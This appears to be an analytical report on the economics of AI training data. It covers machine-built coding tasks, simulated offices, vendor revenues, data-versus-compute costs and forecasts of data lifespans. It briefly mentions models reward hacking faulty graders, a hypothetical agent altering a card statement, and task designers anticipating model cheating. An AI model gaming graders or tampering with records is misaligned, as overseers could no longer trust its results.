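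Reflection got a similar result with a mixture of bought, public and machine-generated tasks. Its Beam model was given no web search tasks in the first 83% of its RL training, but its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. Training on varied tasks evidently improves general working habits, but no study has yet shown that tasks designed by experts do this better than others.

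### Coding tasks built by machines

There are many public bug fixes, but the supply is finite and most are unusable. *SWE-smith* (2025) adds to it by having a model or program introduce bugs into a working repository, keeping each bug that makes at least one existing test fail. In a trial on Flask, a popular web framework, it created 267 bugs in 23 minutes for $2.47, or less than a cent each. An earlier hand-built dataset had only 11 tasks from the same repository.

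Models may learn less from cheap synthetic bugs than from real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained the same model on different datasets and found that the SWE-smith dataset gave slightly worse results than a much smaller set of real bug fixes. It concludes that realistic data is more effective than large amounts of synthetic data. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the result may not hold for RL.

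Synthetic bugs have also become more realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real fixes to teach a model how to introduce bugs into correct code. Judges considered the new bugs more likely than earlier synthetic ones to occur in real software in 56% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the version.

Automated collection of real fixes has also improved, and the set-up work that once confined such datasets to a few well-known projects no longer needs people. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extended the process from Python to 20 programming languages and released 32,079 tasks without checking them by hand, along with more than 120,000 tasks from changes with no linked issue. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) raised the success rate for setting up environments from 16.5% to 57.2% and built more than 100,000 of them.

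An AI developer who wants code that models haven't been trained on may still have to pay for it. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups for their private repositories.

### Workplaces built by machines

Machines can also build other kinds of environment, if the tasks have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent received a category such as trip planning, collected data from the web, and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote a simple task with a solution and a grader, and gradually made the task harder.

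In one of DeepSeek's tasks, the model has to plan three days of travel without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant meals must total less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a plan meets them. DeepSeek kept only the environments whose tasks its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

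Most office work has no such simple check, and a generated office may lack information the job requires. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve the second problem by planning backwards from the finished document to the facts it depends on, then finding real files or writing new ones to supply them. A model attempts the task and reports anything that makes it impossible, such as a missing freight charge of 15 cents per carton in a comparison of suppliers. Another model adds the charge, and a third checks that the addition doesn't complete the comparison for the model attempting the task.

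This produced 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model carry out the tasks and used its trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that rates models by comparing their output, one of their models rose from 879 to 1,565 points. In separate experiments, better planning and repair of the environments together added 81 points, while a stronger model to imitate added 235.

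For RL, an office task also needs a reliable grader. Reflection has an agent write the instruction, files, correct answer and rubric together, starting from a real professional document. Another model checks the result, and the agent gets up to ten rounds to fix it. Because the agent and the checking model come from the same family, Reflection then has a model from a different family review the tasks that pass. Only about 42% of those tasks pass the second review, which suggests that models from one family miss many of the same faults.

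Developers go to this trouble because current training uses so many tasks. Reflection collected several million tasks of all kinds and kept nearly one million. At vendors' usual prices, a million tasks would cost $200 million to $2 billion. Reflection describes vendors' tasks as difficult and high-quality but expensive, and used them alongside public tasks and its own.

### What people still do

DeepSeek has gone furthest in using models to build tasks. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it trained a model to write tasks by rewarding it for making them difficult and free of serious faults. For each coding task, one agent designs the task, another prepares the code and tests, several attempt it, and another inspects both the task and the attempts. A repair agent then fixes any problems. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of V4.1-Flash's improvement in post-training to better data and environments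 rather than new training methods.

The tasks still depend on people's work. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use its latest model in their ordinary work and can choose to share the records. DeepSeek's agents copy the business software that appears in these records and turn employees' complaints and the model's failures into new tasks. If a bookkeeper reported that their agent had altered the card statement, for example, the system could build many variations on that mistake. DeepSeek thus gets an expert's knowledge of what goes wrong without paying the expert to write a task.

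Some tasks depend on work that people did for reasons other than producing training data. Public coding tasks use developers' bug fixes and tests, and Reflection's office tasks begin with documents that professionals wrote for their jobs.

The paid work that remains includes reviewing automated quality checks. Reflection runs more than 15 AI-based checks on its command-line tasks, including one for whether the grader tests everything the instructions require. Expert annotators assess how well these checks work and identify where a model's output doesn't match what the check was meant to measure. Reflection then rewrites the check definitions, improves its task generator and tells vendors what to fix.

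## What the seven cases share, and what spending records show

The seven documented cases, in order of date, compare as follows.

| Case | What people produce | Skill needed | Time or price per item | What the tool must do | Main quality failure | Nearest machine substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Short answers and rankings | Clear writing, judgment | Not published | Show forms for rating and sorting | The model copies writers' mistakes | Answers from a stronger model |
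| Llama 2, 2023 | Choices between two answers | Judgment | About $1.30, by a later estimate | Connect to live models | Raters favour length and flattery | An AI judge |
| PRM800K, 2023 | Labels on reasoning steps | Advanced mathematics | About 30 seconds to verify a step | Show a solution step by step | Subtle errors get through | Finishing a solution many times from each step |
| PixMo, 2024 | Spoken descriptions, points, questions | No special training | 60 to 90 seconds of speech per image | Transcribe speech, save clicks | Missed details | Captions from a model |
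| HealthBench, 2025 | Rubrics | Medicine | Not published | Try out criteria on an AI grader | Physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion | Rubrics a model writes from a reference answer |
| AgentNet, 2025 | Recordings of computer work | Everyday computer use | About 6 minutes, under $1 | Record the screen, mouse and keys | Detours, missing reasons | Successful attempts by a stronger agent |
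| Coding tasks and simulated offices, 2025–26 | Tasks and graders | Programming or a profession | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Run, reset and inspect software | Reward hacking, faulty graders | Tasks that software collects or agents write |

### From giving answers to defining success

InstructGPT's labellers wrote answers for the model to copy, whereas a professional who writes a task for a simulated office defines success and lets the model work out how to achieve it. The bookkeeper with the expense claims would have written a reply about the hotel bill in 2022, but in 2026 plants the duplicate, decides whether marking it void is as acceptable as deleting it, and tries to anticipate how a model might cheat.

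Once models are fairly competent, the second job is usually a better use of an expert's time, because one grader can score thousands of attempts. But mistakes also do more damage, because a wrong figure in a grader penalises every correct attempt, while one in a demonstration spoils only that example. Such faults turn up even in well-known sets of tasks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人.

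The tools changed along with the work. InstructGPT's annotators needed only forms, but Llama 2's needed live models and AgentNet's needed a recorder. Mercor's simulated offices have to run nine applications and log whatever the model changes.

Machines can now do at least part of the work in every row of the table, but several substitutes still start from something a person made. Machine-made step labels need a known final answer, the best machine-written rubrics in Scale AI's study needed a reference answer, and automatically collected coding tasks need a bug fix that a programmer has already written.

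The pattern has exceptions. PRM800K's labellers were already checking work in 2023, and they were PhD students. PixMo and AgentNet came later but paid people without special training to produce examples for a model to imitate. The skill required therefore didn't rise steadily, and neither did the price. Older kinds of work, like that done by InstructGPT's labellers, also continue. After Katya's rubric project ended, Mercor offered her a job rating chatbot conversations on things like tone and following instructions, according to a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Many of the conversations seemed to be with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

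### What the vendors earn

Seven published cases can't show where most of the money went, so vendors' accounts are a useful check. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the 2026 figure, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT.

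Gross revenue counts everything customers pay, and Mercor passes about two-thirds of it on to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The summary also puts Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) at $2 billion in June. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, which fits the more than $4 million a day that The Star reported in August.

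Mercor's growth seems to have come from higher pay per contractor rather than from more contractors. In October 2025 it had over 30,000 active contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, according to Contrary Research. Ten months later its daily payments had more than doubled, but the reported number of contractors was still 30,000. If the two counts are comparable, the average contractor was working longer hours, earning more per hour, or both.

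Some of Mercor's growth came from business that rivals lost. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped working with Scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that customers leaving Scale partly explain why Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March to over $450 million in September. One vendor's revenue can therefore grow faster than overall demand.

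Figures for the other vendors are patchier. Some are estimates from the investment research firm Sacra, in *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure*.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026, annualised | 茄子 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion | April 2026, annualised | Sacra |
| Scale AI | $870 million or $1.5 billion | 2024 | Contrary Research; Sacra |
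| Turing | $300 million | Around 2024 | Contrary Research; Sacra |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million | 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Micro1 | $100 million | December 2025, annualised | Contrary Research |
| AfterQuery | $100 million | April 2026, annualised | Sacra |

These add up to about $6 billion a year. The total is rough because it mixes years and methods, and the 2024 figures for Surge and Scale are probably well out of date.

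### Signs of a move to environments

Mercor announced its purchase of Deeptune, which builds simulated business software, on 9 July 2026. Mercor evidently expects to sell more environments, and because it sells human feedback, it also has good reason to own a product that might replace some of that feedback. But Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had personally invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so the purchase is weaker evidence of demand. Handshake made a similar purchase in January, buying Cleanlab to expand into evaluations and environments.

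In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares. Foody says the funding will pay for research, evaluations and more environments. Investors are optimistic about Mercor, but they were buying a share in all its products, including the older ones.

The most direct figure for the shift comes from Scale AI. When it announced a range of RL environments for sale, Scale said that nearly half of its new data training projects involve such environments, a claim Sacra repeats. The figure counts projects, not money, and a project only has to involve an environment to be counted. A customer who spent $20,000 on a copied website and $480,000 on rankings would count the same as one who spent the whole $500,000 on environments. The figure is good evidence that many customers now want environments, but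 it doesn't show that half of Scale's revenue comes from them.

China seems to be following six months to a year behind. 硅星人 describes buyers there moving from labels to tasks, environments and programs that check answers. But Chinese developers also buy demonstrations, paying up to about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of someone doing a piece of work in software. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly discussing a $300 million investment at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

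### Cuts to generalists and the move in-house

If developers now want specialists to define success, generalist annotators should be losing work. The best-known example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in September 2025 laid off at least 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. That was about a third of the team, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reports that the company told staff it was reducing its generalist tutors and said publicly that it would increase its specialist tutors tenfold.

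The layoffs may also have been partly an ordinary reorganisation or an attempt to remove weaker staff. The team's new leader, Diego Pasini, had told staff to take tests in subjects ranging from medicine to Grok's personality, including one for "shitposters and doomscrollers", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. xAI may have wanted to save money, or have found that models could do the routine labelling. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the company's public statements don't show which are.

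xAI's later hiring doesn't fit a simple switch to specialists. In early 2026 it recruited accountants, scientists and comedians, but by June it had paused hiring for such roles, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Days later it replaced Pasini with an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink business. The team still included hundreds of experts, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports. Because one company's hiring is a poor guide to the whole market, the September layoffs don't prove that developers no longer needed generalists, nor does the June pause prove that they no longer needed specialists.

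xAI's cuts attracted attention partly because the tutors were its own staff. Most of its rivals rely on vendors' contractors, who can lose their work without anyone announcing a layoff. Katya's cancelled project and the Instagram tagging job that reopened at lower pay show how insecure the work is, but not whether a machine took it over.

Developers are also doing more of the work themselves. Barber and Denain cite job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic for people to build environments. They add that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. In a field like AI research, a developer's own staff are the experts. Ordinary employees can supply data too, as DeepSeek's do by sharing records of their work. Musk told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that Grok would learn from their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok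 Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

Cost is one reason for a developer to pay experts directly. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that hired the same experts itself could save up to a third of its bill, minus the cost of finding, managing and checking them. Since quality control is the hard part, the real saving may be much smaller.

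In-house work makes vendors' revenue harder to interpret. A fall in Mercor's sales could mean that developers want less human data, or that they are employing the same people directly.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

Two analyses reach seemingly opposite conclusions because they measure different things. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. Barber and Denain conclude that spending on computing will "still dwarf" spending on environments.

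| | Zhu and Kang | Barber and Denain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies | $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments over a year |
| Computing | Final training runs of leading models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | About $19 billion, OpenAI's projected research and development computing for 2026 |
| Result | Data costs 3.1 times as much | Computing costs 19 times as much |

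Zhu and Kang count the vendors' revenue from all customers but only the final training run of certain models. They acknowledge leaving out the experiments that come before that run and the cost of building data centres. Barber and Denain count nearly all of a developer's research computing but only one type of data. Their two figures also come from different companies, and Anthropic's is an amount it discussed spending but is not known to have spent.

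A fairer comparison is between all human data and all research computing. The vendors' combined revenue of about $6 billion is less than a third of the $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing alone. Vendors' revenue leaves out in-house work, but that would have to be very large to reverse the result. Computing is the larger expense overall, although human data may well cost more than a model's final training run.

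*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a much larger computing figure from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. That sum presumably covers many years and includes running models for customers, so it isn't comparable with a year's spending on data.

Zhu and Kang also give two less convincing examples, each based on a single model. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples for RL. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price per example, its data would have cost $60,000.

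Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing if their price of $100 per example were ten times too high. But $100 is what a person might charge to make each example, and MiniMax didn't report paying people for them. MiniMax's data would have cost less than its computing at any price below $3.57 per example. An AgentNet recording cost about $1.40, including its added reasoning, and machine-made coding bugs cost less than a cent each. Tasks written by professionals would cost far more than $3.57 each. Whether data costs more than computing depends mostly on how many of the examples a developer had to pay someone to write.

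The computing for a bought RL task seems to cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, estimates $2,400 of computing for each one, while the usual top price for a task is $2,000.

The claim that human data costs are growing much faster than computing costs is also doubtful. Zhu and Kang say labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. Scale and Surge alone earned about $2.1 billion in 2024, using the lower figure for Scale. If their combined revenue had grown 88-fold, they would have earned only about $24 million in 2023, which is hardly believable. The 88-fold figure is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it is largely due to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

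### What revenue can't show

None of these records divides spending by type of data, and a single project can combine several types. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending is the best clue to what environments might be worth. That is about a sixth of the vendors' combined revenue, a large share for one buyer. However, nobody outside the company knows how much it spent or how much of the work it did in-house.

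Rising revenue doesn't necessarily mean people are producing more data, either. A developer that replaces ten generalists at $20 an hour with two lawyers at $400 an hour spends four times as much for a fifth of the working hours. Some of what vendors sell as expert work may not come from experts. 硅星人 reports rumours in China of experts lending their names to synthetic data.

Revenue also can't show whether the data improved anyone's model, because a vendor gets paid even for data the developer later throws away. Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on what they buy by training models with and without a particular dataset, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. These tests are the right way to find out what human data is worth, but a developer has little reason to publish the results, since its rivals could then buy from the best suppliers without paying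 for the tests.

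## Forecasts of how long each kind of data will stay useful

Even after estimating what a dataset is worth today, a developer has to guess how long it will stay useful. Data loses value in three ways. The model may learn to do the task reliably, as when an agent corrects the expense claims in every attempt. The model may also change until old judgments no longer fit it, as with Meta's early Llama 2 rankings. Finally, a machine may learn to produce the same data at lower cost, as happened with step labels.

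It matters which of these is happening, because a dataset and the demand for its type can have very different lifespans.

| Cause | Effect on an existing dataset | Effect on demand for more human data of that type |
|---|---|---|
| The model masters it | Has little left to teach that model | Moves to harder examples, if people can still make them |
| The model changes | Loses value with each new version | Repeats, because the buyer needs fresh judgments |
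| A machine makes it more cheaply | May stay as useful as ever | Falls |

A batch of rankings may become outdated within months, so developers keep ordering more. A copied website may stay useful for years, but a developer pays its maker for it only once.

An environment can also outlast the tasks inside it. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, and a developer can replace the easy ones as models improve. Coding environments more often contain a single task, and such an environment stops being useful when its task becomes too easy.

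### OpenAI's two projections

The best-known forecast of data spending came from OpenAI, a buyer of data. *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) reported in October 2024 on financial projections that OpenAI had prepared for investors. They included $500 million for data in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*. OpenAI expected this to fall to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. PC Gamer gives the $500 million as the figure for "this year", which can make the projection look more recent than it is.

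OpenAI's reasons aren't public. PC Gamer suggested that OpenAI might train more on AI-generated data, and The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* inferred that the company would rely less on outside sources.

A 2025 article in The Information reportedly gave a projection of $8 billion in 2030, 40 times the earlier figure for roughly the same date.

The two projections may not count the same things. The Decoder mentions OpenAI's licensing deals with media companies alongside the falling data costs, so the 2024 figure may include payments for existing text. The 2025 article is about teaching models to use business software such as Salesforce and Zendesk, so its figure presumably includes the cost of simulated software and of the experts who write tasks for it. When OpenAI made the first projection, o1 was about a month old and hardly anyone was selling such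 simulations.

Different definitions probably don't explain a 40-fold gap, though. If the 2024 figure of $200 million covered both licences and human work, it would have left little for either. The earlier projection could be right only if OpenAI recorded most of its spending on human data under another heading.

Nobody can prove the 2024 forecast wrong until the end of the decade, but spending has so far gone the other way. In mid-2025, the host of The Cognitive Revolution relayed Manu Sharma's claim that every leading Western developer was spending more than $1 billion a year on training data. Sharma sells such data, so he has reason to make the market sound large. But Anthropic had discussed spending that much on environments alone, and Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does.

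OpenAI's forecast seems to have held for about a year, even though OpenAI had better information than almost anyone and no data to sell. The $8 billion projection deserves similar caution. If it is right, OpenAI alone will spend more in 2030 than the roughly $6 billion a year that the main vendors now earn from all their customers.

### Mechanize's forecast of task prices

Mechanize sells RL tasks. In August 2025 its founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. They also expected developers to move from tasks made by programs or large numbers of low-paid contractors to tasks that full-time experts spend months designing.

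Their argument starts from the computing that each task uses. They estimated that one attempt would soon run to about 500,000 tokens, and they valued a million tokens at $15, the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts per task:

cost of one training run = 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million × 64 = $480

cost over five training runs = 5 × $480 = $2,400

At the 100,000 tokens per attempt they were already seeing, the same calculation gives $480 over five runs, close to the $500 they then considered the least a developer should sensibly pay for a task. They compared spending $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of computing to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

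By January 2026, five months into the forecast period, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. The top of that range is just below "a few thousand dollars", and the rest is well below it. There is no comparable public survey of prices for August 2026, so it is still unclear whether the forecast was right.

Some of the inputs are debatable. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek describes 16 for R1-Zero, and using that number would cut the total to $600. For hard tasks, 64 is still reasonable, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or even 128. The $15 is a retail price, so it measures a developer's lost revenue only if customers would have bought the same computing.

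The tyre argument is sound on how much a developer should spend on a task, but it doesn't address whether to spend that money on people. The same money could pay for agents to build the task, as DeepSeek's agents did for V4.1-Flash. The second half of the forecast has therefore been less accurate than the first. Developers now train on very large numbers of machine-made tasks, and Mechanize itself tells job applicants that task-making is already partly automated and that it expects to automate more of it.

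An earlier Mechanize essay has a similarly mixed record. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued that developers had got what they could from cheap, repetitive labelling. They said progress would now depend on full-time specialists, because even skilled contractors lack sustained context if they work only occasionally. Demand for skill has grown, but Mercor still relies on about 30,000 contractors, and people were still tagging Instagram videos for $16 an hour.

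The essay also claims that environments keep their value better than datasets, much as a game can engage players of many skill levels. This is true of the software but less so of any particular task. A spreadsheet program can be used for both March expense claims and a company's year-end accounts, but once a model has mastered the expense claims, someone or something still has to create the year-end accounts task.

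### What the vendors expect

Vendors usually argue that there will always be another skill to teach, rather than that today's datasets will last. Sharma said in mid-2025 that the industry was "still in very early days" of making AI systems good at everyday office work. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, calls environments the next frontier and believes that artificial general intelligence is a decade away. On that timeline, Surge would be able to keep selling data for new skills for another ten years.

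Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to measure how much work is left by matching 29 public tests of AI agents to official lists of occupations and their tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions, and the tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%.

These numbers overstate what models have left to learn, so the map is better evidence of gaps in public testing than of future demand for experts. The map includes only tests that the best models have not yet largely solved, so a task that models do almost perfectly can appear as uncovered. It also leaves out the private tasks that developers already train on. Some occupations on the list consist mainly of physical work, which models cannot learn from copies of office programs.

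#### From credentials to personality

Jemma White, chief operating officer of Prolific, expects demand for experts to fade. In an interview after Meta's June 2025 deal with Scale AI, she said that developers had spent the previous 12 to 18 months looking for PhDs, linguists and scientists, but that this phase "won't last forever" because models were starting to surpass the people who trained them. Asplund reports in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety* that White sees "humanity" as the next frontier and expects companies to want people chosen for traits such as perceptiveness, resilience and a calm temper, both to produce data and to judge whether models are safe. She also expects regulation to increase demand for human checks within five years.

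Prolific has a stake in this, because it has profiled about 200,000 active participants on such traits. But White has a point about expertise. Kourabi and Patel report that by January 2026, the best model's work was as good as or better than an expert's on about 71% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The experts who helped create the test had an average of 14 years' experience.

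Experts can still be useful to a developer whose model matches the average expert, because the developer wants the cases where the model fails. In October 2026, more than a year after Meta's deal, PYMNTS found recruiters offering lawyers $400 an hour. White gave no date for the end of the credentials phase, so this doesn't refute the forecast, but it does show that the phase has continued well past the interview.

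There are some early signs of the next phase. Kourabi and Patel saw more spending on photography, music and design, where taste matters more than a degree. xAI's recruitment of comedians was another sign, but it later paused. The forecast about regulation may well prove right, though it mostly concerns checking finished models rather than training new ones.

#### From AI developers to other companies

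According to 茄子, Mercor told investors that it expected AI start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and model developers to account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

The forecast could come true without AI developers buying less. If their 91% share of first-half revenue also held for Mercor's annualised $2 billion in June, they were paying it about $1.8 billion a year. If they paid the same amount in 2030, they would make up less than a third of Mercor's revenue once the total passed about $5.5 billion. However, a company with one main group of customers would also want to find others if it thought that group might leave. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to depend less on vendors such as Mercor.

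Mercor's chief executive, Foody, argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. An agent needs to know both how people generally do a job and how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. The second is hard for a general model to learn. For example, one company marks duplicate claims as void while another deletes them, and a model can't learn this difference from accounting practice alone.

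But the people who know this already work for the company, so it may not need Mercor's outside experts. That is consistent with Mercor's own forecast that its gross margin will rise from 33% to 56% by 2030 (茄子). Direct costs, mostly contractors' pay, would then fall from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue. Total pay to experts could still grow, but Mercor is evidently planning to earn more from things other than experts' time.

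### The case against human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They don't think synthetic data from a fixed procedure will solve the problem, because improving models will soon outgrow that data. They think a model should instead learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

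One example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, with a proof checker verifying which were valid.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that depend on an expert's opinion, because an expert who judges an action before seeing its consequences can't reward a better strategy that they fail to recognise. For example, someone who eats a cake can judge the recipe better than a baker who only reads it. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards based on measurable results, such as exam scores, sales or a user's resting heart rate. People would still say what they wanted and whether they were satisfied, but a little of this feedback, mostly from unpaid users, could guide a lot of independent learning.

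For the expense claims, a model could learn from whether employees disputed its corrections and whether auditors later reversed them. This would be a better test than the bookkeeper's rubric, which can contain mistakes. But the audit might come a year later, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time would ruin about 99 sets of accounts for each one it got right. Simulated offices exist because mistakes in them do no harm and the results come back in minutes.

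Besiroglu and colleagues accept much of this. They say developers will need custom environments until AI systems can learn by trial and error in the real world, as people do. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when that will be possible. In April 2025, Silver and Sutton considered the transition imminent. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues the idea, so he too now has a commercial interest in the essay's argument.

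They predicted that experience would dwarf human data in volume, and this has arguably happened already. Mechanize estimates that a single expert-written task produces 32 million tokens of attempts in one training run. Yet spending on human data has also risen. A few pages from an expert can be worth $2,000 even if they are a tiny share of what the model learns from, because they define the task the model is attempting.

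Scale AI published a reply describing both opportunities and challenges in the change. The company had little reason to worry, since it now sells environments as well as labels.

#### Once a model has the skill

In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the blogger andersonbcdefg argues more bluntly that once models have a skill, they can produce unlimited cheap examples of it, so the value of any dataset or environment that teaches it tends towards zero. Low-paid crowd workers' labels lost value this way in 2023, when models began to label text better than they did. The blogger predicts that the same will happen to the work of the engineers and PhDs who replaced them.

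Vendors could keep making new environments, but according to the post, each one has to be harder than the last, and vendors would compete with unemployed programmers, AI coding agents and free public projects to build it. Someone who could simulate open-heart surgery well enough to train a model on it might do better to train the model themselves. Eventually, the post predicts, only a handful of people would know anything worth teaching, and OpenAI could contact them directly.

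This is a good description of what happens to a single skill, but a weaker one of total demand, because it depends on experts running out of useful things to teach while models still have things to learn. So far, vendors' revenue has grown as models have improved. The argument also equates usefulness with price, but an old environment can help train the next model, or a competitor's, long after its first buyer has stopped paying for it.

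#### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Evidence that machines can't replace experts goes out of date quickly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice items that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had already labelled. Among the four models without built-in reasoning, the best average accuracy was 68.9%. Even within law, the top score was 86.5% on one set and 47.5% on another. Asking the four models to think step by step lowered their average scores, and the two reasoning models showed no statistically significant advantage in most comparisons. Letting three models discuss their answers helped somewhat.

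The study is good evidence that experts were still worth paying for this kind of labelling in early 2025, but weak evidence about December 2026, because its newest models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The researchers also didn't have individual experts take the same test, so the 68.9% accuracy can't be compared directly with one expert's. Experts don't always agree with one another, as HealthBench's physicians showed.

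### Forecasts from people without data to sell

The few independent forecasts from 2026 don't look far ahead. Kourabi and Patel, whose firm sells market research, wrote in January that people still wrote most rubrics. They expected machine-written rubrics to become more reliable as models improved, especially if the models could turn facts from trustworthy databases into criteria. The rubric studies partly support this forecast, at least where the model has a reference answer or other human judgments to work from.

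Barber and Denain expected growth in office work and in longer tasks in which an agent uses several programs. They also reported interest in training models on long conversations with users and in tools that let researchers inspect and change an agent's trajectory. The growth in office work seems to have happened, judging by vendors' purchases and new products during 2026. Their only prediction about the market as a whole was that it would look quite different in a year.

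Kourabi and Patel also describe a threat to vendors from the companies that make business software. These companies know their products' quirks better than anyone who copies them, and some have begun to work directly with AI developers, as the biology software company Benchling has with Anthropic. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google already owns Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to buy imitations, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use the real products. Amazon, however, has blocked most AI agents from its website, which leaves a market for copies of it.

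### How long each type is likely to last

The rough estimates below cover the work that leading developers pay people to do, and they count years from December 2026. Given how OpenAI's own forecast fared, none deserves much confidence beyond about three years.

| Type of data | Likely lifetime | Strongest evidence | What would overturn the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written answers | Bulk demand is already over | Models were producing most of Meta's fine-tuning data by Llama 3 | People's answers train a better model than a strong model's answers do at the same cost |
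| Preference rankings | Months for a batch; at least three years for demand in specialist subjects and matters of taste | Human votes trained a better reward model than AI labels in Driss and colleagues' test | An AI judge predicts a new group's choices as well as its own members can |
| Step labels | Over for training on problems with checkable answers | DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without them | Human step labels clearly improve large-scale RL |
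| Descriptions of images and video | Over for ordinary images; one to three years for professional video | GPT-4o's captions worked slightly better than people's for Molmo, but models still needed filmmakers' critiques | Models describe camera work accurately without professional help, or people's captions of ordinary images beat a current model's |
| Recordings of computer work | Nearly over for everyday tasks; one to two years for specialist software | An AI agent's trajectories beat crowd workers' when both had the same instructions | Specialists' recordings beat a current agent's on the same tasks |
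| Rubrics | One to two years for writing every criterion by hand; longer for supplying the judgments behind them | Models with a reference answer matched physicians' rubrics | Expert-written rubrics train clearly better models even when the machine has a reference answer |
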